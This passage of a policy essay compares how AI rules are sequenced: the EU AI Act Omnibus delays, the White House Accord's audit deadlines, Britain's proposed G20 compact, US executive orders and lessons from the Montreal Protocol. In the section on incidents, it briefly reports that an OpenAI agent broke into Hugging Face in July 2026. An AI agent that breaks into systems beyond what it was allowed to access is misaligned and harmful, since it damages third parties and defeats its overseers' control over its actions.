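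The fixed dates were the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. Tying the start date to the standards would have brought the rules for high-risk uses into force sooner if the standards had been ready by early 2027, but that was unlikely with only one published by October 2026. It would also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. Parliament probably gave up little by choosing fixed dates, but the new dates depend on the same unfinished work as the old ones.

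The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) defended the final deal as easier for businesses to follow while keeping the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. But EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *AI Omnibus deal* that powerful companies could now treat implementation "as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". In *EU*, Amnesty International joined EDRi and several other groups in asking lawmakers to reject the deal.

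The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. In a January 2026 statement, the EDPB, which brings together national regulators, supported the aim of solving practical problems but insisted that simpler administration must not lower the protection of rights. Pingen, summarising the same opinion, notes that the authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. Lawmakers came fairly close to this on marking AI-generated content, giving systems already on the market only four extra months.

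Some people who thought the Act too demanding were also unhappy with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. Critics on opposite sides could therefore agree that the delay settled nothing.

### Which harms waited longer

EDRi points out that organisations already use AI in workplaces, schools, hospitals, public services, policing, migration and the courts. People misjudged by these systems will now wait longer for the Act's duties on human oversight, accuracy and risk management to apply. They'll also find it harder to learn which systems exist. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the public register of high-risk systems would not open until the second half of 2027.

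The delay may be permanent for some products. The Act exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design will not have to comply, and neither will the employers that use it. Under the old date, the same program would have had to comply from its first sale. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but companies and regulators will argue over which changes are significant.

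Systems meant for public authorities get no permanent exemption. They must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them, which still leaves families whose benefits depend on such systems with a long wait.

The exemption adds to the harm from postponing the high-risk rules, but the delay itself may do less harm than it appears to. Without standards or working authorities, the rules would probably have prevented less harm in their first year than intended. Existing discrimination and data protection law also continues to apply. But EDRi argues that the Commission should have addressed the cause of the delay by spending the time on guidance, resources and enforcement instead of reopening the law.

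The Omnibus weakened a requirement that was already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support such understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, is therefore not quite right to say that nothing already in force was rolled back. The change is small, but it shows that lawmakers can weaken a measure that took effect on time when they reopen the timetable for something else.

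### Auditors before standards

The White House Accord has a much shorter timetable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

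- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

An audit compares what a company does with a standard, and for the first month the auditor may have no standard for the new controls. In January she could still check that the safety team exists and can take its concerns to the board. She could also test whether the company keeps promises it has already published, including the thresholds in its safety policy, and record how well its present controls work so that next year's audit has a baseline. But she could not confirm that the company meets its minimum standards for controls.

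It can make sense for a company to hire the auditor before its standards are written, because finding a qualified firm and agreeing on access to secret models takes time, and other staff can write the standards meanwhile. An auditor who arrives early can also point out when a proposed standard is too vague to test. But if she helps write it, she will later be checking her own work.

A bigger problem comes after January because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet all its own deadlines and still have no completed audit a year later. Companies also set their own standards, so one that chooses an easy standard can pass easily, and two companies can both pass while doing very different things.

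Hiring an outside firm also doesn't guarantee a good audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but accountants faced the same question. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress created a public body in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, though those firms at least had accounting standards to work from.

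The companies can also leave the voluntary framework, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding regulation. If it does, the standards that companies write for themselves in January will be an obvious starting point. Using them could save months of work, but it could also make a lenient first standard hard to replace.

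### Britain's choice to start abroad

Britain has put international principles ahead of a domestic law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

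There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British rule that no other country shared might lead some of them to launch elsewhere. Shared definitions would also spare companies from reporting the same incident in several ways.

The first step may never happen. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international coordination is close to impossible under present conditions. The United States and China each put national advantage first, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. A compact among G20 members might avoid these obstacles by staying general, but then it would give those drafting a British bill little to work from.

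Many useful measures don't need an international agreement. Britain could act alone to protect whistleblowers or require its public bodies to report harmful AI errors. If Parliament waits for the compact before passing those measures, it will be acting as if the compact had to come first, when that order is only a political preference. The government could instead start a bill on domestic matters now and leave space in it for whatever the G20 agrees.

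### When the first step blocks a stronger one

An early rule can also get in the way of later ones. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the leaked bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

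Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill is a draft that never took effect, so it can only illustrate the danger. But the House and Senate drafts from earlier in 2026 also combined new federal duties with limits on the states, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

The effect depends on whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states can exceed, so they can still add stronger requirements if the first federal law is weak. If the law sets a ceiling, states can't go further, and nobody can strengthen a weak federal rule until Congress passes another law. Companies that benefit from the weak rule have a strong reason to oppose one.

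Supporters of a ceiling are right that fifty different rules for testing the same model would waste the time of scarce specialists and burden small companies more than large ones. This argument is strongest for testing frontier models, which rarely depends on where a customer lives. It is much weaker for laws on hiring, insurance or children's use of chatbots, which states enforce locally and which a federal law on catastrophic risk wouldn't replace. A federal bill could override only the state rules that cover the same duties, and only once the federal duties were in force. People who put present harms first would then have less reason to oppose it.

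The requirement to prove imminent danger is also a problem for anyone who wants to sequence measures by evidence, because by the time a court had enough evidence that disaster was close, the company might already have released the model. Someone who fears false alarms might still think the high standard is worth that risk.

### A change of government

In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land calls the underlying logic of the two orders "structurally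 identical".

The United States therefore took the same first step twice, and went 17 months without it in between. The second version was also milder than a May draft, giving the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, told PPC Land that Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks.

The earlier version of Smith's rule for programmes that a new government might scrap favoured measures with short lead times. An executive order fits that advice because a president can sign one without waiting for Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A statute takes longer to pass and needs another vote to repeal, though legislators can also amend their own timetable, as the Omnibus shows.

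Support from several sides may protect a measure better than its legal form. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the June order, and that Mark Warner, a leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed but also criticised it. By then Anthropic had restricted Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a group of trusted partners. The president had rejected the review when the danger looked distant, but accepted one once such a model existed. The timing suggests that new capabilities helped change which measures came first, but it doesn't prove that they were the main cause.

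### What incidents can and can't bring forward

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may be the most likely route to strong international rules. They argue that governments refuse to cooperate until the consequences of doing nothing become too severe. A sudden, highly visible disaster can weaken the people who normally block action, but only until attention moves on or a new crisis begins.

They identify four factors that determine whether reform follows:

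- People have to see the event as a shared crisis instead of an isolated failure.
- Someone needs accepted authority to act.
- Institutions must already exist that can carry out the decisions.
- The main players need incentives to keep the reforms after the emergency.

The 2007–08 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 were already there to respond. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. In response, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies and clarified some norms of state behaviour, but they didn't adopt anything comparable to the new banking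 rules.

So far, the response to the AI agent incidents of 2026 looks more like the response to WannaCry. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of an OpenAI agent breaking into Hugging Face in July, and two months later six companies signed the White House Accord. These events fit the claim that incidents create openings, although the accord had other possible causes, including worry about AI-assisted hacking. They don't yet support the larger hope of binding international rules, because the accord is voluntary, its signatories are all American, and Burnham's compact is still a proposal.

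The four factors help explain why. The break-in directly harmed one company, and many people could see it as an ordinary security failure. The US testing centre had no permanent leader, so it was poorly placed to take charge. The White House could use its existing contacts with American companies, but no institution gave it similar contacts in Beijing. China had also suffered no obvious loss that would make cooperation more attractive.

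Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that these incidents weren't the kind of crisis they meant, but that makes their claim hard to test. If an event counts as a crisis only when major reform follows, no evidence could contradict the claim. A better test would set in advance how large an event must be, for example by looking at what governments did after every AI incident that disrupted an essential service in several countries. In December 2026 there were too few such cases to learn much.

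The EU provides the clearest example of an incident changing the order of measures. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. A scandal then broke over the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban such "nudification" after the scandal. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the rules for high-risk uses.

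The ban moved quickly because lawmakers already had a suitable bill open, as Wilkinson and colleagues would predict, and because companies could obey it without waiting for a full set of European standards. The harm was also easy to understand and had identifiable victims. EDRi agrees that the harm is severe but objects to how the ban was introduced, because the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. EDRi also points out that the Act still permits emotion recognition against migrants, a harm that caused no comparable scandal.

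This kind of reordering favours sudden, visible harms. Gradual harms can also get attention, as when the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare-benefits scandal, but by then officials had been wrongly accusing families for years. The outcome also depends on who takes part in the decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules that followed the financial crisis. A plan that relies on crises to start its later stages may therefore leave to chance which harms are addressed and who decides.

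Preparation can reduce that problem. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and defining in advance what would activate emergency powers. These steps would also help prevent a repeat of WannaCry. Microsoft had released a fix two months before that attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

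### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful comparison because its later stages came ahead of schedule. It limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments disagreed about how strong the evidence was and how much to cut, so they began with a partial reduction and tightened the limits twice in five years.

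| Meeting | Commitment by industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998–99 |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996 |

Several safeguards made this easier. The treaty requires members to review its controls at least every four years using the latest scientific and economic evidence. If they can't reach consensus on a faster schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can adopt one that binds every member without further ratification. By contrast, the EU changed the high-risk dates through a full legislative negotiation, in which companies and campaigners could reopen other parts of the Act.

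Funding helped keep developing countries in the agreement. They had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help them pay for the change. The amended treaty acknowledges that these countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on that money and on access to technology. The AI Act required each EU country to name authorities by August 2025 but had no comparable fund to make sure they were ready.

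The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. This is a linked package, in which people accept one measure because it comes with another. The Omnibus was also a package, combining a delay that companies wanted with a ban that campaigners against image abuse wanted. But job applicants and benefit claimants, whose protection it postponed, got nothing in return.

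The treaty's design was only one reason it succeeded. Scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 they had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell. Both developments made stricter limits easier to accept, and the review procedure mattered because it let governments respond quickly. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

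The history of CFC limits is also relevant to Britain's choice. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and a few other countries took similar steps. They acted without waiting for international principles, and the American ban gave US companies a reason to want the same limits on foreign competitors. Governments also agreed on a general convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, so a framework for negotiations was already in place when that alarming evidence appeared.

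AI is harder to govern this way. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and instruments could measure the chemicals in the air. When scientists detected unexplained emissions of one CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Nobody can measure discrimination, or the danger of an unreleased model, from a distance. Advanced AI also has no substitute that would give its developers the same profits with less risk.

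The protocol's early choices created new problems. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs under the existing treaty, although this time the change required ratification. A staged plan for AI will probably need similar corrections, especially if its first rules push developers towards methods with different dangers.

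### Which safeguards have worked for AI

Fixed dates have worked when the preparation was complete or hardly necessary. The AI Act's first bans and its rules for general-purpose models started on time, although companies had asked for a pause on the latter. The high-risk rules also had a fixed date but did not start on time. The new regulation says the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but this wording is in the preamble and carries no penalty if the Commission is late.

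The Commission could make the next date more credible by committing now to publish its own technical specifications if the standards aren't ready by, say, June 2027. Companies would then have something to follow, and a slow standards committee would no longer be a reason for delay. The specifications might be worse than finished standards, so this fallback would suit duties such as record-keeping better than difficult technical tests.

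Automatic rules have a longer record in banking. Since the financial crisis, international regulators have scored the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure could do. Banks whose scores pass set thresholds face closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators don't need a new political agreement each time a bank grows, although national authorities still have to apply the rules. The method works partly because banks already report the necessary figures. AI developers don't yet publish comparable figures on the danger from their models, and they would have to start before similar rules could work for AI.

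Public opposition has also preserved parts of a later stage. Providers that decide their system isn't high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area, must record that decision in the EU's public database. The Commission proposed removing this duty. EDRi and other groups campaigned against the change, and the final law kept the duty but required less information. Regulators and journalists can still start from the database when they look for companies that have exempted their systems from the high-risk rules.
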